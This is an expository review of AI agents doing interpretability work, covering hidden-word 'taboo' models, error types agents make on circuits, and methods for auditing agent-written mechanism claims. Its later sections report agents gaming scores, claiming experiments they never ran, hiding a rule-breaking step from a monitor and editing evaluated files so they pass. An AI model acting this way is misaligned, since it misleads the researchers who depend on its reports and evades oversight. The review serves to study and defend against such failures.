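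The models in the hidden-word task are called taboo models, after the game in which a player describes a word without saying it. If features for "moon" are active in a conversation that never mentions the moon, an agent can find the word from the graph's feature labels, without using its edges. This is the easy situation that Karvonen and colleagues describe, so success at it doesn't show that an agent could explain an ordinary mistake. If the model gives hints, an agent that reads only the hints also has a good chance of finding the word.

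A tool can also learn not to reveal the secret. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes activation oracles trained on the activations of taboo models. These oracles could find the secret word but, like the models they were reading, did not reveal it. Software that lists active features can't learn this behavior, although the agent reading the list might.

Circuit Oracle's baselines only partly address CHIVE's objection. Graph-free methods designed for each task did no better than Circuit Oracle's one general system, which is useful if an auditor doesn't want to build a new method for every question. But these baselines don't isolate the effect of the graph, because Circuit Oracle also has a capable language model, written instructions for each task and tools for steering the model being studied, any of which could account for its results. CHIVE calls for a comparison with the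 same agent, given the same instructions and other tools but no graph. On any task where Circuit Oracle only equals a graph-free method, there is no evidence yet that the graph adds anything.

### Would edges help where activations didn't?

An edge estimates how strongly one thing in the model influences another, which the activation readings did not do. Karvonen and colleagues themselves suggest that causal claims may need access to a model's weights or circuits, though they add that better tools for reading activations might be enough.

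A graph would probably help in the Twitch case. If an agent traced the output "xqc" backward, a strong path should lead to the place in the prompt where "xqc" was a default value. The descriptions of famous streamers would then matter less, because the agent could compare the sizes of the two influences.

An ordinary attribution graph would probably miss the cause of another behavior that CHIVE found. Qwen3-8B, running with visible reasoning, had to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers. The cause was the show's position, which probably affected the attention pattern. With attention frozen, the graph would show that information came from the first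 item but not why. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) builds graphs for selected tokens of a model's reasoning, which may catch cases where the stated reasons don't match the computation, but graphs built with frozen attention would have the same limitation.

Long transcripts are a practical obstacle to using attribution graphs. CHIVE's transcripts run to 8,000 characters, or roughly 2,000 tokens. At about a hundred active features per token, the raw graph would have some 200,000 feature nodes. And if the behaviour is spread over a whole answer, as when a model turns a comedy into a story of psychological decline, no single token is the obvious place to start.

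Averaging over whole turns may make attribution graphs more useful. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs of whole conversations from features that each represent a full turn instead of a token. In one 14-turn conversation, the assistant's output broke down into repetition. A person traced this back to a feature for detecting adversarial prompts, and from there to features for nuclear weapons and domination in earlier turns. The same search using summed per-token features led to "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which did not explain the repetition. Both graphs had numerical edges, but only one gave a plausible explanation, so an agent can learn as little from edges between unsuitable features as from activations. The plausible explanation may also be wrong, and it comes from a single conversation.

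In the only direct measurement so far, the attribution graphs that Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 didn't improve its predictions. But that test had two main handicaps, a fixed pipeline and transcoders that predated the planted rules. An agent that could explore graphs of an ordinary model would avoid both.

CHIVE's published claims would make it fairly easy to test such an agent. Qwen3-8B is a natural model to study, because it was one of the two target models and transcoders already exist for the Qwen-3 family. The agent would predict the effect of the same edits under four conditions:

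- with the transcript alone
- with the transcript and a list of the graph's labelled features, but no edges
- with the full graph
- with the same graph after shuffling its edge weights

The difference between the second and third conditions would measure how much the edges help. The fourth would show whether the agent used the weights or just gained confidence from having a graph. Software computes the graph from the original prompt alone, so providing it wouldn't break the rule against running the edited prompt.

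The most informative claims would be those the transcript-only predictor is unsure about. When Karvonen and colleagues kept only these claims (probability between 0.25 and 0.75) in their tests with visible reasoning, the predictor's score fell from 0.87 to 0.78. That leaves more room for a tool to help, but the existing tools still gave no uplift. With around 1,500 claims, an uplift much smaller than 0.02 would be hard to tell from noise, so the test could show that graphs give an agent a substantial advantage but couldn't rule out a slight one.

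## What errors do agents make when they analyse circuits?

An agent can make errors at any point between its first guess about a circuit and its final write-up. Nobody has published a systematic count of the errors agents make on attribution graphs. The most detailed record is of HyVE, because Khan and colleagues scored each stage separately. They tested it on small planted component circuits and on one arithmetic circuit in Llama-3-8B. For other errors, the evidence comes from agents that search for single features, audit whole models or do general AI research.

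The table shows how HyVE performed at the first three stages with each of four language models. The first two columns are human ratings from 0 to 2 on 17 components, and the last column covers the whole benchmark.

| Language model | Hypothesis follows from the observation | Plan tests the hypothesis | Code runs without error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.94 | 1.71 | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.94 | 1.24 | 93% |
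| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.94 | 1.41 | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 1.41 | 0.71 | 62% |

### Hypotheses that go beyond the evidence

HyVE has to observe a component before it proposes a role for it. One of the researchers scored each hypothesis against the observation behind it, giving 2 points if the observation fully supported the hypothesis, 1 if the hypothesis added unsupported details, and 0 if it ignored or contradicted the observation. With each of the three commercial models, 16 of the 17 hypotheses got 2 points, but with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a smaller open model, only 7 did. Qwen often started from a valid but generic observation and added specifics it had no evidence for, such as roles for individual neurons.

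HyVE wrongly guessed that an MLP layer detected spam by combining information from earlier tokens. The layer actually checked each token against a list of keywords. The agent had seen only that the layer was strongly active at every position, mostly because of a few neurons. An MLP layer can use information from earlier tokens only if an attention head first brings it over, and the agent had no evidence that one did.

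The rating measures only whether the agent's hypotheses followed from its observations, and such hypotheses can still be wrong. It also came from a single person who could see the right answers.

To address this, Khan and colleagues made observation a separate stage. Removing that stage hurt Claude's task accuracy most, but GPT-5.4 described components as well without it (0.47 against 0.46).

Agents that explain single features also overreach. Parkhamchuk and Payne compared their agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, with Delphi, a standard library that has a language model describe a feature from examples in one pass. Delphi's wrong descriptions tended to be vague, while the agent's tended to be too specific. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, also overreached when it read the weights of an image classifier. It assumed the outputs were in their usual order, but Ahmed had deliberately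 changed the order.

### Tests that check only part of the claim

Qwen's plans averaged 0.71, so its typical experiment fell short of even a partial test. Two model judges rated every plan in the benchmark and ranked the four models in the same order as the human raters. Raters often disagreed about individual plans, so the order is more reliable than the exact scores.

One of HyVE's weakest plans was for a planted model that multiplied each number in a list by the length of the list, turning 2, 4, 6 into 6, 12, 18. The model's first MLP layer computed the length, but HyVE guessed that it applied some non-linear transformation to each token. HyVE planned to replace the outputs of the three most active neurons with their averages and to test neuron 84 separately. These tests could show whether those neurons matter, but not whether the layer transforms each token or computes the length.

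Removing a component is the simplest intervention, and agents often choose it even when it can't answer their question. HyVE's instructions already state that every listed component is causally relevant to the task, which is true in the planted circuits, so the agent learns nothing new from an experiment that only shows that the model needs a component. To learn what the component does, the agent needs an experiment whose result would differ between two possible roles. The agent ran one when it swapped the first layer's outputs for "x" and "c" and checked whether the model then treated one token as the other.

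An agent without a fixed workflow may not run any interventions, and Claude Code ran them in only 15 of its 31 tasks.

HyVE's forced validation stage guarantees that the agent runs an intervention, but not that the intervention tests the claim. The stage improved the descriptions only slightly. On the same tasks, 94% of HyVE's code calls succeeded, compared with 69% of Claude Code's.

The agent that Haklay and colleagues built could also run interventions, but it matched the published explanations no better than a single prompt did. Recalled or guessed answers may have hidden any benefit.

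### Code that fails and claims that stay untested

GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but nearly half of its code calls failed. Agents made errors with array shapes and token positions, and they sometimes did not store their output in the variable that HyVE reads, so HyVE got nothing back.

GPT-5.4 left more components unresolved than Claude or Gemini, even though HyVE returns the error message and allows up to five attempts per stage. If each of GPT-5.4's calls failed independently 48% of the time, all five attempts would fail in only about 2.5% of cases (0.48⁵). The agent probably either repeated a mistake it hadn't diagnosed, so that its failures came in clusters, or stopped before using all five attempts.

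When HyVE runs out of rounds, it keeps its latest hypothesis as a tentative explanation, even though this hypothesis has not passed any test and the agent may just have refuted it. The write-up can then fail to distinguish it from validated explanations, because the prompt for the final summary states that all components "have been validated" and has no separate place for those that haven't. Khan and colleagues recommend keeping failed and incomplete experiments visible to human reviewers.

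One proposed but untested fix is to give agents helper functions that leave less room for mistakes. HyVE already has a library of helper functions, and misusing them was a common error. Another possibility is to have GPT-5.4 plan the experiments and Claude write the code, since each is strong where the other is weak.

### Mistaking a signal for a cause

The Llama-3-8B circuit contained four decoys, components that seem to carry the answer but that the model doesn't need. Gemini 3.1 Pro got seven of the circuit's ten components wrong, often because it assumed that a component that seemed to carry the answer also caused it.

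One decoy was the MLP in layer 31. Through the logit lens, its output gives the correct sum an average score of 15.67, the first number in the problem 15.07, and the sum of the first two numbers 14.57. The layer promotes all three almost equally, so the high score for the correct sum is not strong evidence that the layer writes the answer, and silencing it hardly affects accuracy. An agent that checks only the correct answer's score will miss this, although comparing it with the scores of a few wrong numbers takes little extra code.

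Another decoy was an attention head in layer 26. The right answer was among the three tokens the head promoted most on 39% of prompts, but the head gave 59% of its attention to the marker at the start of the text and less than 3% to the numbers being added.

The forced validation stage didn't solve this problem. Gemini had to run interventions under the same rules as Claude and GPT-5.4, which mostly recognised the decoys.

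Newer models also misread their own measurements. In SAEScientist-Bench, the feature-search benchmark, Tan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to find a feature for Portuguese. The model sensibly wrote the same sentence about a trip to the bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then submitted a feature that activated more strongly on the English sentence (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81). The feature scored 13.9 overall, against 95.0 for the expert's.

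GLM-5.2, an open model, had to find a feature for clinical symptoms. The feature it chose had an activation of 70.25 on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms, but GLM-5.2 dismissed this as negligible in its report. The feature actually responded to the format of clinical documents. When the researchers amplified it and asked the model containing it to introduce itself, the model wrote a rambling patient history.

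In both cases the agent designed a good control and then ignored the result. Tan and colleagues don't say how often this happened, but they say agents frequently misinterpret their measurements. Agents can also use such controls well. When Opus 5 looked for a cat feature, it found a candidate that was active on sentences about cats but also on "Copycat killer" and "Catalytic converter". It concluded that the feature detected the letters "cat" and rejected it.

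The agents' tools can make this kind of error harder to avoid. Tan and colleagues' agents could measure activations but not steer the model, so they couldn't check what a feature causes. On six test prompts, the Portuguese features chosen by Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Luna produced no Portuguese when amplified.

Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent could steer features, but rarely did because steering didn't raise its scores. They estimate that about 15% of the features they examined are best described by their effect on the model's output, and that all current automated methods describe these features wrongly. A human expert described one such feature as anticipating a next word related to applications. This description scored 55% on a test of predicting which text activates the feature, while Delphi's description of the input patterns scored 85.5%. Describing output features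 wrongly would be a serious error in an attribution graph, where much of the mechanism may depend on features such as "say a capital".

### Getting stuck on an early idea

Anthropic's investigator agent tended to fixate on early hypotheses and lose track of long investigations. Parkhamchuk and Payne saw both problems in their feature agent, which kept refining bad hypotheses instead of starting over.

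Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found similar problems in general AI research. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper. Both agents dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours, never fundamentally changed their approach after that, and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. The researchers who wrote the two papers clearly rejected the results.

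Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **Parallel runs.** Anthropic's investigator won more often when many agents ran at once and pooled their findings. This is a way around fixation rather than a cure, since each agent can still get stuck.
- **Stored notes.** Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent wrote better explanations when it retrieved its saved findings first. But the finished agent still averaged 81.6% on 27 features, slightly below Delphi's 83.8%. These scores may be a poor guide, because human experts' more careful descriptions averaged only 67.6%.
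- **Fresh sessions.** Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents develop training methods that make small models behave better. Each attempt started in a new session with a file recording what the agent had already tried. The agents reliably improved their scores, but the paper's headline comparisons don't isolate the effect of the fresh sessions.

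Agents that go back to look for new candidate features more often don't necessarily perform better. In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, Gemini 3.8 Flash did this after testing some candidates in 88% of investigations and Kimi K3 in only 17%, but Kimi K3 came first overall and Gemini sixth. An agent that starts with a well-chosen candidate has less need to reconsider, so you can't tell from this rate alone whether an agent is stuck.

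### Leaving evidence unread

An agent can also miss the right explanation because it never looks at the relevant evidence. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on file reviews of material such as a code repository or a set of mathematical proofs. All the files in each review fitted into the models' context, and a file counted as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. The agent still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of runs.

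Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents reported a defect 83.2% of the time if they had seen all the lines needed to identify it, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. The study tested file review rather than circuit analysis, and its tasks were demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the problem. But an agent reading a graph with hundreds of nodes could also stop early.

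Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to sub-agents increased the number of complete reviews. HyVE's design is stricter because the surrounding program goes through the list of components, so the agent can't skip one. This works for a circuit with two components, but would take a lot of compute for every feature in a large graph. An agent that reads everything may still fail to act on it, as happened in the audits of models with planted behaviours.

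### Chasing a score

An agent that can see its score may try to raise the score instead of answering the question. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent rephrased one explanation 45 times, trying to raise its score. As they revised its instructions, its explanations also moved closer to the style of Delphi's explanations, which their scoring method rewarded.

Researchers at Arcadia Impact, an AI safety organisation, describe a more extreme case in *automated alignment runs are hard to study* (2026). Several agents running on Claude Fable 5 had to collect evidence for a blog post, and a language model scored each draft. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the scores varied at random, so they kept resubmitting almost the same text in the hope of a lucky high score. The researchers told them to do good science instead, but the agents kept following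 the original instruction to raise the score.

When the researchers repeated the run with Claude Opus 4.8, the agents again chased the score. One agent went back to collecting data after a restart cleared its context, but it returned to chasing the score as soon as it lost first place on the leaderboard. In the team's most successful run, the agents reached the top score almost at once. Since they could not raise it further, they designed harder tests of their own.

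An agent analysing a circuit could easily keep changing the strength and layers of an intervention until one setting produces the effect it predicted. If it reports only that setting, readers will mistake a lucky result for strong evidence.

### Optimistic write-ups

Goodfire found that its research agents were biased towards optimism, and describes three forms of the problem:

- **Shortcutting** means replacing a result the agent couldn't get with something made up. One agent that couldn't download a dataset offered to draw a figure of the trend it expected to see.
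- **P-hacking** means presenting weak results as strong. An agent may call an F1 score of 0.5 a "meaningful signal", although F1, a measure of classification accuracy, runs from 0 to 1. It may also highlight the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result.
- **"Eureka"-ing** means taking a bug for a discovery, such as accepting 100% accuracy at face value when an error in the code produced it.

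Goodfire gives no figures for how often these errors happen. It attributes them partly to research having no equivalent of the tests that show a programming agent whether its code works. The agent has to judge for itself whether a result is good enough and whether it is too good to be true.

Agents may also report experiments they never ran. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) notes that agents may claim results their code doesn't produce, and the FAR.AI talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* mentions agents that claimed to have run ablation studies when the code showed they hadn't.

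Goodfire's main remedy is a critic, a second agent that looks for errors. Some of its critics review a finished experiment, some watch the work and interrupt when they see a shortcut, and some answer a researcher's questions during a run. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in experiment code that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote. Goodfire doesn't report how many errors the critics catch or miss.

Agents don't always fix the errors they find. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents to submit drafts to AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that human experts later raised. Across dozens of rounds, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and continued with the same unpromising research. They also presented negative results as substantive findings when the experiments were too small to support them.

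In a study by Chen and colleagues, each agent had to write a short paper describing its method before training a model, and it couldn't change the paper after seeing the results. One monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, and another rejected the method if the code didn't match the paper. The software scored only methods that had passed these checks. The researchers still detected cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, including resubmitting an unchanged method to get a luckier score and hiding a rule-breaking step from the monitor. The true rate may be higher, since this counts only detected cheating.

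HyVE has a weaker version of this safeguard. The agent must write down the result it expects before it runs an intervention, which makes it harder to reinterpret the outcome afterwards, but no critic checks whether the experiment is a good test.

### Do newer models make fewer errors?

Goodfire expected many of these errors to disappear as models improved, and the evidence on code gives this some support. Kirgis and colleagues' agents completed all the engineering for their projects without human help, so GPT-5.4's high failure rate may already be out of date. Tan and colleagues also found that models with higher scores on a general index of ability tended to be better at finding features (rank correlation 0.80).

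Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within the Claude and GPT families were more honest about incomplete work. In 80.4% of the file reviews that left something unread, the agent either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap. The rate was 59% for Claude Opus 5 and about 95% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the researchers required agents to delegate to sub-agents, 83% to 100% of the incomplete reviews were still misleading. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

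The newest models in these comparisons date from summer 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated Khan and colleagues' stage-by-stage analysis with newer models. In Goworek and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra repeatedly made a mistake about the rules of Whac-A-Mole, which suggests that agents still give wrong explanations.

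## How can a mechanism claim written by an agent be checked?

Suppose an agent has read the Dallas graph and reports that the model reaches "Austin" through "Texas". As evidence, it cites the imagined investigation, where setting four "Texas" features to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.44 to 0.15. Anyone who doubts this can first check the agent's own files, which takes little effort, and then run new experiments on the model. Checking the files mostly catches careless mistakes and invented results, while the experiments test whether the claim is true.

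MechEvalAgent, the evaluation agent from *The Story is Not the Science*, automates the early checks. It runs on Claude Code and judges whether research is coherent (the plan, code and report agree), reproducible (repeating the work gives the same results) and generalizable (the findings hold on new inputs or models). Sub-agents answer yes-or-no questions from a checklist and give a reason for each answer.

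Its developers tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. In ten, an agent tried to replicate a published finding, and in another ten, an agent explored an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. Many dealt with component circuits and none with reading an attribution graph, but the same checks would work on a graph reader's report.

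### Does the report match the code and logs?

In this check, the auditor compares the agent's plan with its code, and its conclusions with the outputs the code recorded. MechEvalAgent reports that 80% of the 30 projects failed at least one item in this check. The most common fault was a main result with no error bars or significance test, which occurred in all 20 agent-run projects and about 40% of the human repositories.

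Other mismatches between claims and evidence were worse. One agent, replicating the indirect-object circuit, wrote that its evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. In its log, the circuit alone retained −4.2% of the model's performance, so on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent claimed to have found the circuit that recognises unanswerable questions, although removing that circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. The talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* describes a third case, in which a "validation" step never ran the model and only checked whether each component was on the agent's starting list.

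Checking the code can also show that a criticism of an agent is mistaken. A human judge criticised one project for switching to GPT-2 Medium without justification, but the code used that model only when another failed to load.

Reading the report alone is a poor substitute for running the code. MechEvalAgent's developers tested one version that saw only the final report and another that could read the code but not run it. On average, these versions agreed with human experts on about 45% of items, less than the 50% expected from tossing a coin. Both failed projects too readily.

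The Dallas report would fail this check if the notebook contained no intervention on the four features, or if the log showed a probability of 0.40 for "Austin" after the intervention. Either would remove the agent's evidence, though the claim could still be true. If everything matches, the auditor knows only that the agent did what it described.

### Do the experiments give the same result again?

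For this check, MechEvalAgent starts a fresh session of the same language model and gives it the plan and the code but not the report, so it can't copy the conclusions. Another agent compares the new results with the old ones and allows a difference of up to 5%.

More than 90% of the projects had at least one failure under this heading. This figure overstates the problem, because the checklist counts every block of code that fails to run, even when the agent fixes the error in the next block, as agents often do. The more serious failures concern the results. In a replication of the acronym circuit, the agent reported a score of 0.66 but didn't mention that it had used only the first 20 examples. Although the rerun gave a better score, 0.72, the reported score didn't measure what the report claimed, and the human judge had missed the problem. Human researchers' code had gaps too. One repository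 lacked the scripts for two of the paper's experiments, and another contained a notebook that wouldn't open.

Rerunning an agent's code can't reveal a flaw in the experiment if the code gives the same misleading number each time. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, had agents reproduce machine-learning papers in 30 long runs. The code ran successfully in 93% of them, but the agents had sometimes quietly changed the experiment. For example, they cut the dataset or the training time, or replaced a component that wouldn't train with a lookup table that already held the answers.

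Yu and colleagues address this by listing, before any code runs, the components, datasets and baselines the experiment must include. Software then checks the finished code against that list, as well as checking the numbers. This works well for reproducing a paper, because the list comes from the paper. For a new claim, the list would have to come from the agent's own plan, and the check wouldn't catch a weak plan.

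An intervention on one fixed prompt involves no random sampling, so a rerun of the Dallas experiment should give almost exactly 0.15. If it gave 0.38, the most likely cause would be a setting the agent didn't report, such as the intervention strength or whether attention stayed frozen. The auditor should reject the number until someone finds the cause.

### Does the claim hold on new prompts?

MechEvalAgent's generalizability check is the least demanding of its three checks. The agent gets up to three attempts to find a suitable new model or input, and one success is enough. The check found few failures, all in human-written repositories. In some cases the agent checked only whether the early layers of a new model did roughly the same job, which the human experts considered too shallow. The developers say that passing this part of the checklist doesn't guarantee a result will transfer.

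Counting successes over many prompts, as Patel and colleagues did with their two-hop questions, is more informative than finding a single success. For the Dallas claim, an auditor could replace "Dallas" with Houston, Oakland and a few dozen other cities, and write down in advance which state features should appear in each graph. If the model named the right capital for most of these cities without using any state features, the claim would be wrong as a general account.

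An attribution graph covers one prompt, so a claim that fails on Houston might still be right about Dallas. The failure limits the claim's scope but doesn't refute it. Agents should therefore state which prompts a claim covers, since "the model reaches Austin through Texas" could refer to one sentence or to every question about the capital of Texas.

Real graphs differ between prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) builds graphs that trace how a model comes to represent a concept, such as toxicity, instead of how it chooses a token. Across 100 prompts, the graphs shared a core but differed outside it. The features that best predicted the concept appeared in the graphs 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature. So an auditor needn't worry much about some differences between the Dallas and Houston graphs, as long as "Texas" is in both.

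### Does the answer depend on the mechanism?

The checks so far could all succeed on a claim that is merely correlated with the truth. The "Texas" features might be active whenever the prompt mentions Dallas without contributing to the answer. Testing this requires interventions, and researchers distinguish two properties:

- **Necessity.** Removing the mechanism makes the behaviour go away.
- **Sufficiency.** Restoring the mechanism, when everything around it is different, brings the behaviour back.

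*Comparing across possible worlds*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains necessity and sufficiency as two directions of patching. To test whether a component is necessary, the experimenter keeps the original run and replaces only that component's value with its value from a different prompt. To test whether it is sufficient, the experimenter starts from the different prompt and inserts only the component's value from the original run.

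Barez and colleagues score both necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance without the mechanism to normal performance. With the probability of "Austin" as the performance measure, the Dallas claim's necessity score is 1 − 0.15/0.44 = 0.66. Sufficiency is performance with only the mechanism intact, divided by normal performance. If "Austin" had a probability of 0.30 when everything except the "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital" features took its value from another prompt, the sufficiency score would be 0.30/0.44 = 0.68.

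According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Human-made explanations also fall short of some criteria. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) applied formal tests to six published circuits. The circuits that researchers had hard-coded into models passed, while those discovered in trained models met the criteria to varying degrees.

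A low necessity score doesn't always refute a claim, because the model may have a backup, as the Llama-3-8B arithmetic circuit does. If "Austin" stayed near 0.44 without the "Texas" features, the simplest explanation would be that Haiku doesn't need them, but its direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin" might also be making up for their loss. The auditor should block that route too and see whether the "Texas" features then make a difference.

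A high score can mislead as well, because almost any disruption may damage an answer. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which concerns claims about how models explain their own answers, proposes subtracting the part of the effect that has nothing to do with the variable in question:

specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I_0)

Here Δ(I_C) is the effect of the intervention on the mechanism, and Δ(I_0) is the effect of a control intervention that matches it in every relevant way except which variable it acts on.

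The choice of control can change the conclusion. Removing the "Texas" features lowered "Austin" by 0.29, and removing random features lowered it by 0.03, so the specificity is 0.26. But random features are a weak control. Suppose the auditor instead removed "large city" features that were active on the same word, in the same layers and at about the same strength, and "Austin" fell by 0.14. The specificity would then be only 0.15. If removing these matched features lowered "Austin" as much as removing the "Texas" features did, the experiment would not support the claim.

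Barez and colleagues use "specificity" differently, to mean the share of an intervention's total effect that falls on the behaviour of interest. If removing "Texas" lowered "Austin" by 0.29 and lowered the correct answers to two unrelated questions by 0.02 and 0.04, the share would be 0.29/0.35, or 83%. A low share would suggest that the intervention had simply damaged the model.

### Does it survive rewording?

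A mechanism can pass every causal test on one sentence and still depend on how that sentence happens to be worded. *Query Circuits* (2025) finds a separate 500-edge circuit for each of several wordings of one indirect-object question. Only 66 edges appear in every circuit. Another 23 appear in all of them except the circuit for the original wording, so a researcher who studied only that wording would have missed them.

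*Prompt PerturbAItions* (2026) applies the same idea to attribution graphs in three open models. It builds a graph for each rewording of a question, puts the activations on a common scale, and measures how much each feature's activation varies. Features that vary little form the core, and the rest are sensitive to wording. If the Dallas claim is right, the "Texas" features should be in the core.

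*Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) combines these requirements into a single rule, triangulation. A claim passes only if the mechanism is necessary and sufficient, and remains so across versions of the prompt that differ in language, script or style but not in meaning. The rule also includes interventions that shouldn't change anything. The table applies the rule to the Dallas claim.

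| Intervention | Result if the claim is right | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Set the "Texas" features to zero in the Dallas prompt | "Austin" becomes much less likely | "Austin" stays near 0.44 |
| Replace the "California" features in the Oakland prompt with the "Texas" features from the Dallas prompt | The answer moves from "Sacramento" to "Austin" | The answer stays "Sacramento" |
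| Replace the "Texas" features in the English Dallas prompt with those from a French version | Hardly any change | "Austin" falls sharply |
| Change the features for the prompt's language and leave "Texas" alone | Hardly any change | The model names another city |

Before running any interventions, the experimenter sets how large an effect counts as a success. The triangulation score is the share of interventions that come out as predicted, and it has to be high for every version of the prompt, not just on average. Suppose the pass mark is 0.75, and 45 of 50 interventions succeed in English, 44 of 50 in German and 28 of 50 in Spanish. The average is 0.78, but the claim fails because the Spanish score is 0.56.

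Long suggests running the same tests on placebo circuits, which are random circuits or ones that track something irrelevant, such as the language of the prompt, and setting the pass mark high enough that placebos rarely pass. The rule doesn't require the same components in every language, since a model may use some language-specific parts to do the same job.

Long also limits how far the inserted activations may be from the ones they replace. The same limit would be useful in published graph experiments. The swap that made Gemma-2 2B answer "Sacramento" set the "California" features to ten times their original value. This shows what those features can do at that strength, but not that they do it when the model runs normally.

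Long published the rule with a plan for experiments but no results, so there is no evidence yet on how many circuits it would reject that simpler tests accept. The rule also can't show that an explanation is the only one. If a model has two redundant routes to an answer, both may pass.

Elsewhere "triangulated" means that several different methods agree. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 4*, part of an online grading scheme for claims about mechanisms, also requires that the methods wouldn't fail for the same reason, so it counts a second round of activation patching with new settings only as replication. Its best example is the induction head, for which attention patterns, the weights, the course of training and removal experiments all point to the same mechanism. The feature interventions for the Dallas claim all rely on the same transcoders, so an auditor could add a test that doesn't,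 such as patching the original model's residual stream at "Dallas" with its value from the Oakland prompt. If the answer didn't move towards "Sacramento", the feature-based result would look doubtful.

### Is the graph itself stable?

An agent that reads a graph starts from what pruning left in, which depends heavily on the threshold. Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, tests which parts of a graph depend on that choice. The method computes the full graph once, prunes it under several settings, and gives each edge a stability score:

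s(e) = number of settings that keep edge e / number of settings

Edges with a score of 1 form the consensus circuit. Parekh treats edges with scores from 0.5 up to 1 as possible alternative pathways and rejects the rest as noise.

Pruning uses one threshold for nodes and another for edges. If both get stricter together, each graph contains the next, so the edges common to all of them are simply the strictest graph. This happened on all 50 of Parekh's Gemma-2 2B prompts with three such settings. Parekh therefore varied the thresholds in opposite directions, so that one setting keeps few nodes but many edges and another keeps many nodes but few edges. With nine such settings, the consensus matched a single setting's graph on only 8 of the 50 prompts.

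The consensus circuits were about one-fortieth the size of all the graphs combined. They still held about 81% of the full graph's total edge weight on Gemma and 89% on 20 prompts for Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model from Meta. The extra computation made building the graph take 5.5% longer.

Parekh then used 20 prompts to test whether the consensus nodes affect the answer. The experiment copied their activations from a prompt with a different answer and measured how far the model's output moved towards that answer. The average shift was 19.4 for the consensus nodes and 6.8 for the same number of random nodes. Copying every node from the combined graphs gave 34.2, so the consensus nodes produced 57% of that shift. A third group, chosen to match the consensus nodes in influence, produced a shift of only 1.6. Oddly, these influential nodes did worse than random ones, which makes me less sure what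 the control measured.

The experiment also tested nodes, while the stability score applies to edges. A stable edge from "Texas" to "Austin" would show that the agent's account doesn't depend on the pruning threshold, but not that the original model uses the connection. If the edge survived pruning in only three of nine settings, a reader should treat the claim as a product of the settings until an intervention supports it. The direct edge from "Dallas" to "Austin" needs the same test, because if it survived in all nine, a claim that mentioned only the route through "Texas" would be incomplete.

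All of Parekh's settings start from the same graph, so any error in the transcoders is present in all of them. Barez and colleagues recommend a broader stability test that also repeats the analysis with different random seeds. That would mean training a second set of transcoders and checking whether the "Texas" step appears again. Parekh's prompts were short factual questions, arithmetic and trivia, and graphs for longer or more complex tasks may be less stable.

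### Who checks the checker?

Agents can run most of these checks, but they make mistakes too. In early tests, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating so that they would pass, although its instructions forbade this. When told to copy code and run it unchanged, it sometimes ran only some of the functions or altered the copy without mentioning it. It also tended to pass a project when the checklist was ambiguous. The developers restricted its file access, ran each evaluation three times, and counted an item as passed only if it passed every time.

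MechEvalAgent's developers report that it agreed with human experts on more than 80% of items. It found 67 of the 87 problems that people had identified and raised 51 more. Some of those 51 may not be problems that the experts missed. For instance, the agent and the experts agreed only 30–40% of the time on whether code was redundant, because they read the question differently. Agreement rose to 89.4% when the developers counted a failure only if at least two of the three runs found it. The human comparison is also limited, because each project had only one expert and all three experts helped write the paper.

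So MechEvalAgent would itself need checking, and so would whatever checked it. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to evaluate such evaluators. Adding more models doesn't end the regress if they share the same blind spots. MechEvalAgent's rerun, for example, uses the same language model as the original work. Long warns of a similar circularity when the model that judges whether two prompts mean the same thing belongs to the same family as the model under study. An untrustworthy labelling model could also write misleading explanations.

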